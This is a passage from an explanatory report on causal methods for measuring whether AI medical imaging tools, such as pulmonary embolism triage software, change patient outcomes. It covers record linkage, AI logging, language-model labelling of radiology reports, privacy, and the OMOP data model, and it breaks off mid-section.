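# Measuring whether an AI diagnostic tool changes patient outcomes: linked records and observational methods

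## How an AI finding could change what happens to a patient

An AI diagnostic tool for medical imaging is software that analyses a scan for signs of a particular disease, such as a blood clot in the lungs, a breast tumour or a stroke. In most hospitals a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans, still reads the scan and decides what goes into the report. Developers usually test a tool's accuracy, which is how often its output matches the judgement of experts or the result of a biopsy. But a patient benefits only if the output leads somebody to act differently and that change improves the patient's outcome. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the use of AI in a clinic as an intervention on patients. Measuring its effect on them is then a problem of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

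### One suspected pulmonary embolism

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs, usually after travelling there from a vein in the leg or pelvis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), a study of an AI tool's introduction in a large American hospital system, puts mortality above 30% without treatment and below 10% with it.

A patient comes to an emergency department at night with chest pain and shortness of breath. The doctor suspects an embolism and orders the standard scan, a CT pulmonary angiogram (CTPA). Staff inject a dye that makes the blood vessels appear white, so a clot shows up as a dark gap. The scan, a set of hundreds of cross-sectional images, then joins the reading queue, or worklist, of scans waiting for a radiologist.

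The tool processes each scan as it enters the queue and predicts whether it shows an embolism. In the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe, a positive prediction moves the scan to the top of the queue and puts a bright orange alert on the radiologist's screen, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region. After a negative prediction, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. In this report, a flag is a positive prediction that the radiologist can see.

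A trainee may interpret the scan first. The signing reader, the radiologist who takes final responsibility, reviews it and signs the report. If the report confirms a clot, the treating doctor usually prescribes an anticoagulant, a blood-thinning drug that prevents further clotting and makes bleeding more likely. Hospital staff add later events, such as discharge, a return visit, a bleed or death, to the health record over the following weeks.

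The tool acts between the scan and the report, and every later step depends on people. A correct flag changes nothing if the reader would have seen the clot anyway and the doctor has already started the drug on suspicion.

### Three routes to benefit or harm

An AI finding can most obviously affect a patient by changing the diagnosis. A flag can lead a radiologist to report a clot that would otherwise have gone unreported, or one that is not there, in which case the patient takes a blood thinner unnecessarily. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a comparison on CTPA scans from three centres, radiologists working alone missed 17 emboli and raised 12 false alarms. With the AI they missed 2 and raised 5. The AI by itself missed 7 and raised 36 false alarms, so the combined result depended on radiologists overruling most of the AI's mistakes. These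 figures count errors against a reference standard. How much a patient benefits from a prevented miss depends on the clot and on what the doctors would have done without the report.

A flag can also lead to the same diagnosis sooner. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a study of chest X-rays, divides turnaround time into the wait until a radiologist opens the scan and the time from opening it to the finished report. Moving a scan up the queue can shorten only the wait. The evidence that it shortens the wait for embolism scans is mixed. A review, *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Pulmonary Embolism*, describes work by Batra and colleagues in which scans with a positive prediction went to the top of the list and both waiting and turnaround times fell substantially. It also cites Petry and colleagues,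 who saw the average hospital stay of embolism patients fall from 7.91 to 5.83 days after an AI triage system was introduced. But a 2021 study by Schmuelling and colleagues, cited by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, found that reporting was no faster nine months after installation.

One possible reason is that the alert comes too late. For the median radiologist in the American hospital system, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was already open. Alerts that arrived earlier did so by a median of 8.8 minutes, in hospitals where the average time from order to diagnosis was about 3.6 hours. Moving one scan up the queue also makes others wait longer, and one of those may show a clot that the tool missed.

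The tool can also change where radiologists look and for how long. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, the radiologists looked at the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast's area instead of 11.1%. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and their reading time hardly changed.

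Relying on an AI tool works well when it points to the right place, but readers may miss more cancers when it doesn't. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms, first unaided and six weeks later with AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the readers were somewhat better than before at recognising that there was no cancer. The team had filled this small test set with AI errors, so the experiment shows how readers behave when a tool misses a cancer but doesn't measure how often that happens in a clinic.

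### The screening mammogram

Breast screening is slower, and its patients have no symptoms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in Germany's programme. Two radiologists independently read four images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If they still find it suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for further imaging and, where needed, a biopsy. Of every 1,000 women in the study, about 42 came back for assessment, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had breast cancer.

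A few minutes in the queue matter little here. The tool can affect patients by changing what readers diagnose and how much attention they give each scan. The possible harms are also different, such as a needless recall or treatment of a tumour that would never have caused illness. The AI in the German study tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted readers when they had judged a scan unsuspicious but the software had scored it as highly suspicious. Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans with neither tag nor alert. Part of that gap may be because the tagged scans were easier to read.

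### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

For the patient with the suspected embolism, Y is 1 if the patient dies within 30 days and 0 if not. The potential outcomes are Y(1), the value of Y if the tool is used, and Y(0), the value for the same patient on the same night without it. The effect of the tool on this patient is the difference Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the tool prevents a death, +1 if it causes one, and 0 if it makes no difference to 30-day survival.

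Nobody can compute that difference for a single patient, because the night happens only once. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* calls this missing half of the comparison the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers estimate an average over many patients instead, using people who did not have the tool to stand in for the unseen Y(0) of those who did. Write T = 1 for patients scanned with the tool, T = 0 for the others, and E for an average. The raw difference in deaths then splits into two parts:

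E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T=1] + (E[Y(0) | T=1] − E[Y(0) | T=0])

The part before the plus sign is the effect on the patients who had the tool. The part in brackets is the difference that would have existed between the two groups even without the tool. Suppose 5% of patients die with the tool and 6% without it, but the patients who had the tool were healthier to begin with, and 5.5% of them would have died without it. Half of the apparent benefit then comes from the tool and half from the choice of patients. The data show only the total, and most methods in this field are designed to make the part in brackets zero or to judge how far from zero it might be.

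The notation is also valid only if one patient's outcome does not depend on whether the tool ran on someone else's scan. This assumption clearly fails when scans share a reading queue. In *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) call such a failure interference, or spillover.

### Available, shown, acted on

An estimand is the exact effect that a study sets out to estimate, including what is being tested, what it is compared with, and which patients it applies to. "With the AI tool" can mean at least three things, and studies often shift between these meanings.

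- The tool is available at the hospital where the patient has the scan.
- The tool's prediction is shown to the person reading this patient's scan.
- The reader acts on the prediction.

A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know how making it available affects outcomes across all patients, including those whose scans dropped down the queue and those whose readers were less careful because no flag appeared. This effect is specific to the workflow in which the tool is used. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review of nursing-related research, defines the intervention as the model together with its workflow, including who receives the output, in what form, and what they then do. Under this definition, changing whether the algorithm can reorder the queue makes it a different intervention.

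The German screening study shows how much the three can differ. The software computed a prediction for every woman, but only readers who chose the AI-supported viewer could see it. Among the 260,739 women with at least one such reader, the safety net triggered on 3,959 scans, readers saw the alert on 2,233, and they accepted it on 1,077. Doctors then diagnosed 204 cancers among the accepted cases. The same 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, 91 per 1,000 alerts shown, or 189 per 1,000 alerts accepted. None of these rates is an effect, because each lacks its Y(0). Eisemann and colleagues count the 204 as cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected, which assumes that the other reader would also have missed them. In the comparison group, the software scored another 3,140 scans above the same threshold, but no reader saw an alert. Such silent predictions are valuable because they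 identify patients who resemble those with an alert but whose readers never received one.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, formally distinguish showing someone a recommendation from that person acting on it. They write Z for whether the human sees the recommendation, D(z) for the resulting decision, and Y for the outcome. Their data come from a Wisconsin court, where chance determined whether a judge setting bail saw a computed risk recommendation. Judges' decisions agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases when they had not seen it and about 75% when they had, but seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate.

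Showing a prediction therefore has a weaker effect than acting on it. If a flag changes the reader's decision on 5 scans in 100, and each changed decision lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points, showing the prediction lowers the average risk by one percentage point. This calculation assumes that seeing the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision, an assumption that Ben-Michael and colleagues make explicit. The assumption is plausible in a courtroom, but it fails in radiology when a flag reorders the queue, because the reader may reach the same diagnosis an hour sooner and the earlier diagnosis may save the patient's life. An analyst can fix this by treating the time of diagnosis as part of the decision.

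*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a 2026 paper on monitoring AI tools after their release, makes the related assumption that the model can influence outcomes only through its alerts. The Nottingham experiment is a reason to doubt this, because readers there missed more cancers where the AI had failed to mark them.

### Confounder, mediator, effect modifier

Other variables play different roles in the comparison, and an analyst who confuses these roles can reach a wrong result from good data. A confounder influences both the exposure and the outcome. In the American embolism rollout, the three largest sites had the tool by September 2019, and the other five adopted it between July 2020 and July 2022. Large hospitals may also treat sicker patients and have more staff at night. Hospital size would then affect both a patient's chance of having a scan with AI and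 their chance of survival, and a comparison that ignores it would attribute to the tool differences in survival caused by staffing or by how sick the patients were.

A mediator is a step through which the exposure produces its effect. An earlier read is a mediator because the AI flag moves the scan up the queue, so the report arrives and treatment starts sooner. Analysts adjust for confounders to remove bias, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect they want to measure. If they compare only patients whose scans waited equally long, they exclude any benefit from the shorter wait.

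An effect modifier changes the size of the effect. Queue length is likely to be one, because moving a scan to the top may save an hour when thirty scans are waiting but saves no time when the queue is empty. Reporting the effect separately for busy and quiet periods is therefore useful, since an average over both may not describe either accurately.

### Why researchers use routine records

Randomisation guards against confounding, but very few AI tools have been tested in a randomised trial. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They collected trial registrations from the FDA's summary pages and searched the medical literature. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered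 prospective trial. Three devices had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, such as death, serious illness or readmission. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial.

The count is probably somewhat low because Abulibdeh and colleagues could not open every summary page and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, another review with a similar result, covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and lists six with a randomised trial.

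Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers can usually do this without a new clinical trial, which would be slow and expensive. The product may also change before a trial ends. The software in the German study went through ten updates in under two years. Abulibdeh and colleagues conclude that regulators should require outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients. Joshi and colleagues accept observational methods where randomisation is impossible, if researchers test how far an unmeasured confounder could shift the result.

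Hospitals are already using these tools, and every scan generates several records. The imaging system records when a radiologist opened the scan, the vendor's server stores the AI's prediction, the report names the person who signed it, and the health record shows what happened to the patient. These records are usually in separate systems, under different identifiers.

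## Linking each scan to its AI prediction, its reader and the patient's record

To estimate a tool's effect on patients, researchers need a table with one row per scan, showing what the AI predicted, who read the scan, what that person concluded and what happened to the patient afterwards. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues built such a table for the American embolism rollout. It covers 117,063 CTPA scans from eight sites between May 2012 and August 2024, with final reports signed by 389 readers. The data came from the hospital system's health records, the AI vendor and national registries of healthcare providers.

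Each join needs a key, an item that appears in both sets of records. For scans the usual key is the accession number, which a radiology department gives to each examination.

| Join | Key | Method in the embolism study |
|---|---|---|
| Scan to report | Not stated; usually the accession number | Retrieve the report text and extract the readers' names and the diagnosis |
| Scan to AI prediction | Not stated; usually the accession number or the identifier inside the image files | Obtain from the vendor a prediction for every scan that the tool processed |
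| Reader to the same reader in other records | Provider number or name | Match exactly, then by similarity of names, then with a language model |
| Reader to national registry | Name, then national provider number | Match names with a language model, then look up gender and graduation year |
| Scan to background and outcomes | Patient identifier and date | Find the patient's events and measure the time from scan to event |

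### Choosing the scans and dating the events

The hospital data were already in the OMOP common data model, a standard set of tables and codes for health records, but the researchers selected scans by three of the hospital's own order codes from its Epic record system. All three are for CT scans that doctors order when they suspect an embolism. The study therefore leaves out clots found by chance on scans done for other reasons, such as cancer, and its results don't apply to them. These incidental clots make up 15–30% of embolism diagnoses in the literature that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite.

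Local codes have no meaning at other hospitals, and a hospital can add or retire one at any time. If a new code comes into use around the time of the AI rollout, the mix of patients in the data changes too. In the embolism study, the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% before the tool to 75% after. Doctors may have changed how they use the scan, but a change in coding could produce the same pattern. Counting the scans under each code every month is an easy way to check for a coding change.

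Joining a scan to its prediction is simple if the vendor has kept the accession number. If the vendor has removed it for privacy, analysts must match on patient, site and time, and they can easily pair the wrong records when a patient has two scans in one evening. The tool may also process a scan twice if someone resends the images. Analysts then need a rule for choosing between the two predictions, such as taking the last one that appeared before the reader signed the report.

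For outcomes, the researchers extracted 16.7 million events of 58 types from the hospital records, including deaths, bleeds, return visits and orders for blood thinners. They measured the time from the scan to each event and turned that time into a yes-or-no variable. They also collected 60 background variables, such as blood pressure and earlier clots, and 37 categories of existing illness.

The linked records need exact times, because background information must date from before the scan and outcomes from after it. A doctor may prescribe a blood thinner an hour before the scan because they suspect a clot, or an hour after it because of the report. The first prescription is background and the second may be an effect of the AI, but a record with only the date doesn't show whether the prescription came before or after the scan.

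Repeat scans cause another problem, since 22% of the patients had more than one. If a patient dies 40 days after a first scan and 10 days after a second, the death falls within 30 days of only the second scan. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues date deaths from the patient's first scan, so each death counts once. However, a patient scanned both before and after the rollout then goes into only one group, even though the tool may have processed the later scan.

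Missing events are harder to notice than wrong dates. If a patient bleeds and goes to a hospital outside the system, the record looks the same as if the patient had never bled.

Clocks can also be wrong. When the researchers calculated the time from order to diagnosis, they discarded negative values, which point to a faulty join or a wrong timestamp, and values above seven days. But a clock that runs ten minutes fast produces times that look normal, so this filter would miss it. The few alerts that arrived before the reader opened the scan typically did so by less than ten minutes, so an error of that size could reverse the order of the two events.

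### Identifying the reader

A trainee who interprets a scan before the signing reader is the preliminary reader and may give the treating doctor a first interpretation within minutes. The embolism data include the identities of both readers.

Researchers usually attribute the diagnosis to the reader who signs the final report, but the treating doctor may already have acted on a preliminary reader's diagnosis. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient with a large pneumothorax, a leak of air that collapses the lung. The preliminary reader missed it and the emergency department sent the patient home. Six hours later the signing reader saw it and the hospital called the patient back. A dataset with only the final report would show the correct diagnosis but not the delay.

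The same radiologist can appear under a provider number in the hospital records, a typed name at the end of a report, and different versions of that name in the AI log and the national registry. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues first matched people by provider numbers, including the National Provider Identifier that the US government issues to healthcare providers. They then used fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are, with a threshold of 85%, and used a large language model for the difficult cases. This reduced 889 combinations of name and identifier to 843 people, more than half of whom never signed a report in the study.

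A similarity threshold can merge two people into one or split one person into two. One common score is based on how many letters must change to turn one name into the other. By that score, "Maria Chen" and "Marie Chen" are 90% similar, so a threshold of 85% would merge them even if they are two people. "Katherine Jones" and "Katherine Miller" are only 69% similar, so the same threshold would split them even if they are one radiologist who changed surname. The language model is meant to catch such cases, for instance by using other details in the record, but it can also make mistakes.

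If two radiologists' records are merged under one identity, their habits are averaged and readers look more alike than they are. Splitting one radiologist's records between two identities can do more damage in a study of a rollout. Because the AI log begins only when the tool arrives, the split may fall at that date, with earlier scans under one identity and later scans under the other. That radiologist then drops out of any comparison of the same reader before and after the tool. Researchers can estimate how often both errors occur by checking a random sample of matches and non-matches by hand.

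The link between readers and the registry is also incomplete. Of the 169 readers in the study's table of agreement with the AI, 146 have a recorded gender and graduation year. The other 23 read about 4,000 of the table's 53,880 scans, so any analysis by gender or experience leaves out those scans.

### What an AI log must hold

Health records rarely show what an AI tool did, so this information has to come from the tool's own log. The embolism vendor supplied a yes-or-no prediction for each scan, along with the times when the reader opened the scan, started the draft and signed the report. It also recorded whether the reader had moved the cursor over the AI's key image. A log that supports a study of patient outcomes should hold:

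- the prediction, and the score behind it, which is the number that the software compares with a threshold to decide whether to raise a flag
- the version of the model and the threshold in use that day
- the time when the tool produced the prediction
- whether the prediction appeared on a screen, when, and to which reader
- every run that failed and every scan that the tool skipped, with the reason.

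Version numbers matter because an update can change the predictions a great deal. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes an update to a tool that counts and measures lung nodules. When a hospital ran the old and new versions on the same scans, they gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up.

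The record should also include the scanner's software version. In another case from the same guidance, an upgrade to a mammography system tripled the share of women whom an AI tool marked for recall, to nearly half, although the AI itself had not changed. A researcher who knew only the AI's version number could not explain the increase.

A log may include a field without measuring it reliably. In the embolism log, the average time with the cursor over the AI's image is exactly one minute for every reader. That looks like a default or a rounded value, so the field can show that a reader looked at the image but not for how long.

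PACS-AI, an open-source platform that hospitals run on their own servers, keeps a more complete log. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at six hospitals. The platform stores each run's inputs, outputs, times, model version and clinician interactions, and records whether a person or the system started the run. When a model doesn't run, the log records why, distinguishing unsuitable scans from software failures such as running out of memory.

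In about six weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, the platform attempted 607 runs on X-ray films of the heart's arteries. Of these, 92 (15%) failed, all because the examination contained no images of the type the model needed. Without the reasons for failure, a researcher would have seen only 92 missing predictions and could not have distinguished these cases from crashes.

Kadoury and colleagues also found that the same model could give different results under different versions of PyTorch, a software library for running AI models. The model's version number alone would not reveal such a difference. The team now sends each model with ten test examinations, so that a hospital can check that the model reproduces the original predictions.

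Some platforms ask clinicians to rate the AI's output, but ratings can't replace a record of what readers decided. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 15% of the results, and they reviewed flagged and disputed cases more often than the rest.

### The scans without a prediction

After the rollout, the eight sites in the embolism study performed 62,915 scans. The table that compares readers with the AI by time of day includes only the 53,880 (85.6%) that have both an AI prediction and a reader's diagnosis. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues don't explain why the other 9,035 are missing. The sites may never have sent them to the tool, the tool may have failed to process them, or the predictions may exist but no longer be linked to the scans.

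If scans lost their predictions at random, the only cost would be a smaller sample. The published figures suggest otherwise. Readers diagnosed an embolism in 10.25% of all scans after the rollout and in 10.49% of the linked ones. The rate among the unlinked scans must therefore be

(0.1025 × 62,915 − 0.1049 × 53,880) / 9,035 ≈ 8.8%.

With this many scans, a gap between 8.8% and 10.5% is very unlikely to be chance. Diagnosis rates range from 6.9% to 11.3% across sites, so the gap could arise if links failed more often at sites with low rates. Poor image quality could also explain it. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, a 2021 study of head scans, lost 46 scans at the AI step because the images were inadequate. Images are worse when patients are too confused or breathless to lie still, and these patients may also be more likely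 to die.

Such a difference can make a tool that has no effect appear to reduce mortality. Suppose the tool has no effect, and that 5% of patients with linked scans die, against 8% of patients with unlinked scans. Mortality across all 62,915 scans is then 5.4%. If it was also 5.4% before the rollout, a researcher who compares only the linked scans with the earlier period would wrongly conclude that the tool prevented about four deaths per 1,000 patients. The earlier period contains the same kind of high-risk scans, but the researcher cannot identify and exclude them because no tool tried to process them.

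The simplest protection is to keep every scan in the analysis. To estimate the effect of making the tool available, a researcher needs only the site and date of each scan, so the 9,035 unlinked scans can stay in. To study what readers did with the predictions, the researcher does need the links, and should compare the linked and unlinked scans by site, month, patient's age and outcome, and report the differences.

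Treating a missing prediction as a negative one would nearly double the AI's apparent misses. The linked data contain about 850 of these. Readers diagnosed an embolism in roughly 800 of the unlinked scans, and all of those would be counted as misses too.

### Turning a report into a diagnosis

The AI's prediction is a yes or a no, but the reader's diagnosis is usually a few sentences. To compare them, researchers need a program that labels each report. It has to label "no evidence of embolism" as negative, "known embolism, now resolved" as an old clot, and "cannot be excluded" as uncertain. Most programs use only the impression, the short summary at the end of a report.

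Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used such a program and report no error rate for it. The AI and the reader were both positive in 8.9% of the linked scans and both negative in 87.8%. Only the AI was positive in 1.7%, and only the reader in 1.6%. The scans on which they disagreed are the most interesting for a study of how readers use AI, but there are so few that a small number of labelling errors can account for them.

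Suppose that both the AI and the reader find a clot in 9% of scans, and that the program overlooks the reader's diagnosis in 5% of those reports. The program would then wrongly record a rejected flag for 0.05 × 9% = 0.45% of all scans, about a quarter of the 1.7% observed. Readers would seem to reject 16% of flags when they really reject about 12%. The error would also distort any comparison of outcomes after accepted and rejected flags, because the misclassified patients had a confirmed clot and were presumably treated.

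Some programs make the opposite error and find clots where the reader reported none. *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o* (Mahyoub, Dougherty and Shukla, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 200 reports from routine use, half of them positive. It found every embolism but labelled about 6% of the negative reports as positive. In an earlier test, an older type of language model, which the researchers had trained on 1,000 reports with only 36 positive cases, raised no false alarms but missed a third of the emboli.

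The embolism study's figures limit how large its labelling errors could have been. In 1.6% of all scans, only the reader appeared to have found a clot. Even if every one of those cases were a labelling error, the program could have mislabelled no more than about 1.8% of negative reports. If it had mislabelled 6%, such cases would have made up more than 5% of all scans. The limit on diagnoses the program overlooked is much looser, because they could reach 16% of the flagged scans if readers had accepted every flag.

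When a disease is rare, false positive labels distort estimates of an AI tool's sensitivity the most. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 scans and an AI that never makes a mistake. If 10% of patients have the disease, 1,000 scans are positive and 9,000 are negative. A labelling program that gets 10% of the negatives wrong adds 900 false positives. The perfect AI then agrees with only 1,000 of the 1,900 positive labels, so its sensitivity appears to be 53%.

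Labelling works best when reports follow a template. *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) used 2,923 embolism reports written with a template in use at 14 German hospitals. Fixed rules extracted most of the fields, and a language model handled only those where the rules failed. Together they got 99.8% of the entries right in one hour, compared with 32 hours for radiologists doing the same work. The test measured only whether the labels matched the reports, which can themselves be wrong about the scan. Labelling errors are likely to be more common at hospitals where radiologists dictate reports without a template.

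Even in these templates, 2% of reports recorded only a suspicion of embolism and 0.9% recorded an inconclusive scan. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes uncertainty and vague wording as common in CTPA reports. Because 2% is a larger share than either disagreement group in the American study, the way a researcher classifies uncertain reports could change the results for rejected flags more than the readers' behaviour does. Giving these reports a separate "uncertain" label avoids the problem, and the researcher can then repeat the analysis, counting them first as positive and then as negative.

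### Language models as monitors of a head CT tool

*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) is the largest use of this method so far. It covered 332,809 head CT scans from 37 American radiology practices over six months. Aidoc's AI tool for detecting bleeding inside the skull had flagged 13,569 of them (4%). GPT-4 Turbo labelled the scans' reports as positive or negative, and radiologists reviewed 200 cases to check it. They found that all of its positive labels and 98.8% of its negative labels were correct.

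The study also shows why the data should include the make of scanner. The odds that a flag was false were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on others, though this estimate is imprecise because it is based on 200 reviewed cases. Carey reports in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* that the practices belong to Radiology Partners, whose research institute carried out the study with Baylor College of Medicine.

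The AI had flagged all 200 scans reviewed in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The review therefore provides little evidence about the other 319,240 scans. If the language model wrongly found a bleed in 0.5% of the reports for those scans, the AI would appear to have missed about 1,600 bleeds. The study's sensitivity of 93.6% for radiologists working with the tool has the same limitation, because the sample could not include bleeds that the AI missed.

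Flanders and colleagues monitored a different tool on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals and had much more trouble labelling the reports. Of the nine language models they compared, the best correctly classified 85% of the positive reports and 72% of the negative ones. Several models misclassified scalp bruises as bleeding inside the skull. Two radiologists who reviewed 1,726 reports found 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to label, for example because the impression recorded only that nothing had changed since the last scan.

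The two studies probably differ mainly in which reports they checked. Flanders and colleagues reviewed mostly the hardest cases, where the AI tool and the language models disagreed, so 72% understates how well the model would do across all scans. But the lower figures are the better guide for researchers who study rejected flags, because they work with these hard cases. Flanders and colleagues did not record how many scans the AI tool had failed to process.

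A hand check should therefore include reports from all four combinations of AI and reader results, with more from the two where they disagree. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to match AI findings to report text and have an expert review any discrepancies. That review corrects false disagreements but doesn't catch false agreements. If the AI misses a clot and the labelling program overlooks the reader's diagnosis of it, the scan appears to be negative for both, so nobody reviews it.

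The Royal College of Radiologists considers a full check less necessary for tracking change over time, as long as the method stays the same. But the way reports are written must also stay the same. If a hospital introduces a new report template together with the AI, the labelling program may recognise more diagnoses, and this would look like an effect of the AI.

### Reports that an AI has drafted

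A report is useful evidence of a reader's judgement because the reader wrote it, but newer AI tools weaken that link by drafting the report themselves. Huang and colleagues studied one such tool at a 12-hospital system. It writes a complete draft within seconds of an X-ray, and the radiologist then checks, edits and signs it. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with a draft and 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported earlier without one. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists, who did not know which reports had started as drafts, graded 800 of the reports and found no difference in clinical accuracy.

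When an AI drafts the report, "no pneumothorax" in a linked dataset may mean that the radiologist looked for a pneumothorax and found none, or only that the radiologist left the AI's sentence unchanged. If that AI also made the prediction, some of the agreement between prediction and report comes from comparing two outputs of the same AI. Measured disagreement could fall after a hospital introduces AI drafts, even if the radiologists' own opinions stay the same.

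The amount of editing is only a rough guide, because some edits correct a finding and others only change the style. The typical chest X-ray report needed about 31 word changes per 100 words of the draft, and other X-ray reports needed 63. The wording of a final report is also a poor clue to whether the radiologist or the model wrote it, because the model received the radiologist's name and could imitate that person's usual phrasing.

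Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly compare an edited draft with an independent report, and suggest having a second radiologist read the same X-rays without the draft. Their system stores every draft, whether the radiologist used it, and the final text, so researchers can at least analyse drafted reports separately. Logs should also record each edit and its time, because a reader who deletes a finding has clearly considered it.

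Showing radiologists the AI's prediction causes a milder version of the same problem. In the head scan study by Flanders and colleagues, the radiologists could see the AI's result when they dictated their reports, so the reports were not an independent standard for judging whether the AI was right. This affects a study of patient outcomes less, because the AI's influence on the report is part of the effect being studied, and the result is measured by what happens to the patient.

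### Protecting patients and named clinicians

Every join needs an identifier, so the linked table is more sensitive than any of its sources. An exact date, a hospital and a rare illness can together identify a patient even after names are removed. Hospital staff often match the records and replace each identifier with a random code before researchers see the data.

Hospitals often also shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. This keeps the time from scan to death correct, but it can make the calendar dates too inaccurate for a study of a rollout. A shift of up to six months would put many scans on the wrong side of the date their hospital adopted the tool. The hospital can avoid this by adding a column with the number of weeks before or after adoption, but this reveals some of the information that the shift was meant to hide.

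Report texts contain names and other personal details, so privacy is a concern when a language model reads them. Rohren and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 Turbo that complied with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Hospitals can also run an openly available model on their own computers. In the study by Fink and colleagues, the best open model labelled embolism reports as accurately as the best commercial one, so protecting privacy doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

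Kadoury and colleagues had the PACS-AI platform assessed under Québec's health information law, which they consider stricter than HIPAA. The assessment found no fundamental obstacle, partly because the images stay inside the hospital. It led to seven rules for each installation, which require the hospital, among other things, to mention AI use in the imaging consent form, log who looked at which data and why, and set dates for deleting the data.

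The linked table is also a detailed record of each radiologist's work. It shows how often a named person rejected the AI, how long each report took and which patients later died. An employer could use it in an appraisal, or a lawyer in a malpractice case, but many readers have far too few flagged scans to be judged this way. In the embolism study, the 44 readers with the fewest scans after the rollout read 300 between them. At the average flag rate, that is about 32 flags, less than one per reader.

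Replacing radiologists' names with codes gives limited protection, because the registry adds gender and year of graduation. Three of the sites had only about 20 signing readers each over the whole study, so these two facts will often identify one person there. Researchers can reduce the risk by storing experience in broad bands and publishing results only for groups. The hospital can keep the list that connects codes to names, and agree in advance that nobody will use the data for discipline. This agreement also helps keep the study valid, because radiologists who expect someone to count their rejected flags may start accepting flags they would otherwise have overruled.

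## Storing scans and AI predictions in the OMOP common data model

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues built their linked table for one hospital system. Another hospital could not run the same queries, because its database has different tables and its own codes for a CTPA. With a common data model, each hospital converts a copy of its records to an agreed set of tables and codes, so a program written for those tables works at every site. The embolism study took its hospital records from such a copy, in the OMOP model, but its AI predictions came separately from the vendor. OMOP still has no standard place for much of the information about an AI tool that researchers need to study it.

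Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international research community, maintains OMOP. *Breaking data silos* (Park, Sippel Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reported that the model had 39 tables and that the databases using it covered 810 million patients.

### One program, many hospitals

Converting records to OMOP changes their layout and codes. The hospital moves drug orders into one table and laboratory results into another, and it matches its own codes to standard concepts, which are numbered entries in a shared vocabulary. In the embolism study, for example, IMG1266 is the hospital system's order code for a chest CT for pulmonary embolism. Once the hospital matches that code to a standard procedure concept, researchers elsewhere can find the scans without knowing the hospital's own code.

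A research team can then send its program to every participating hospital. Each hospital runs it on its own computers and returns only totals or estimates, so no patient's record leaves the site. Suppose the program estimates the tool's effect on 30-day mortality at hospital i as θᵢ, with a standard error sᵢ, which measures how far chance could have moved the estimate. The team can combine the hospitals in an average that gives more weight to precise estimates:

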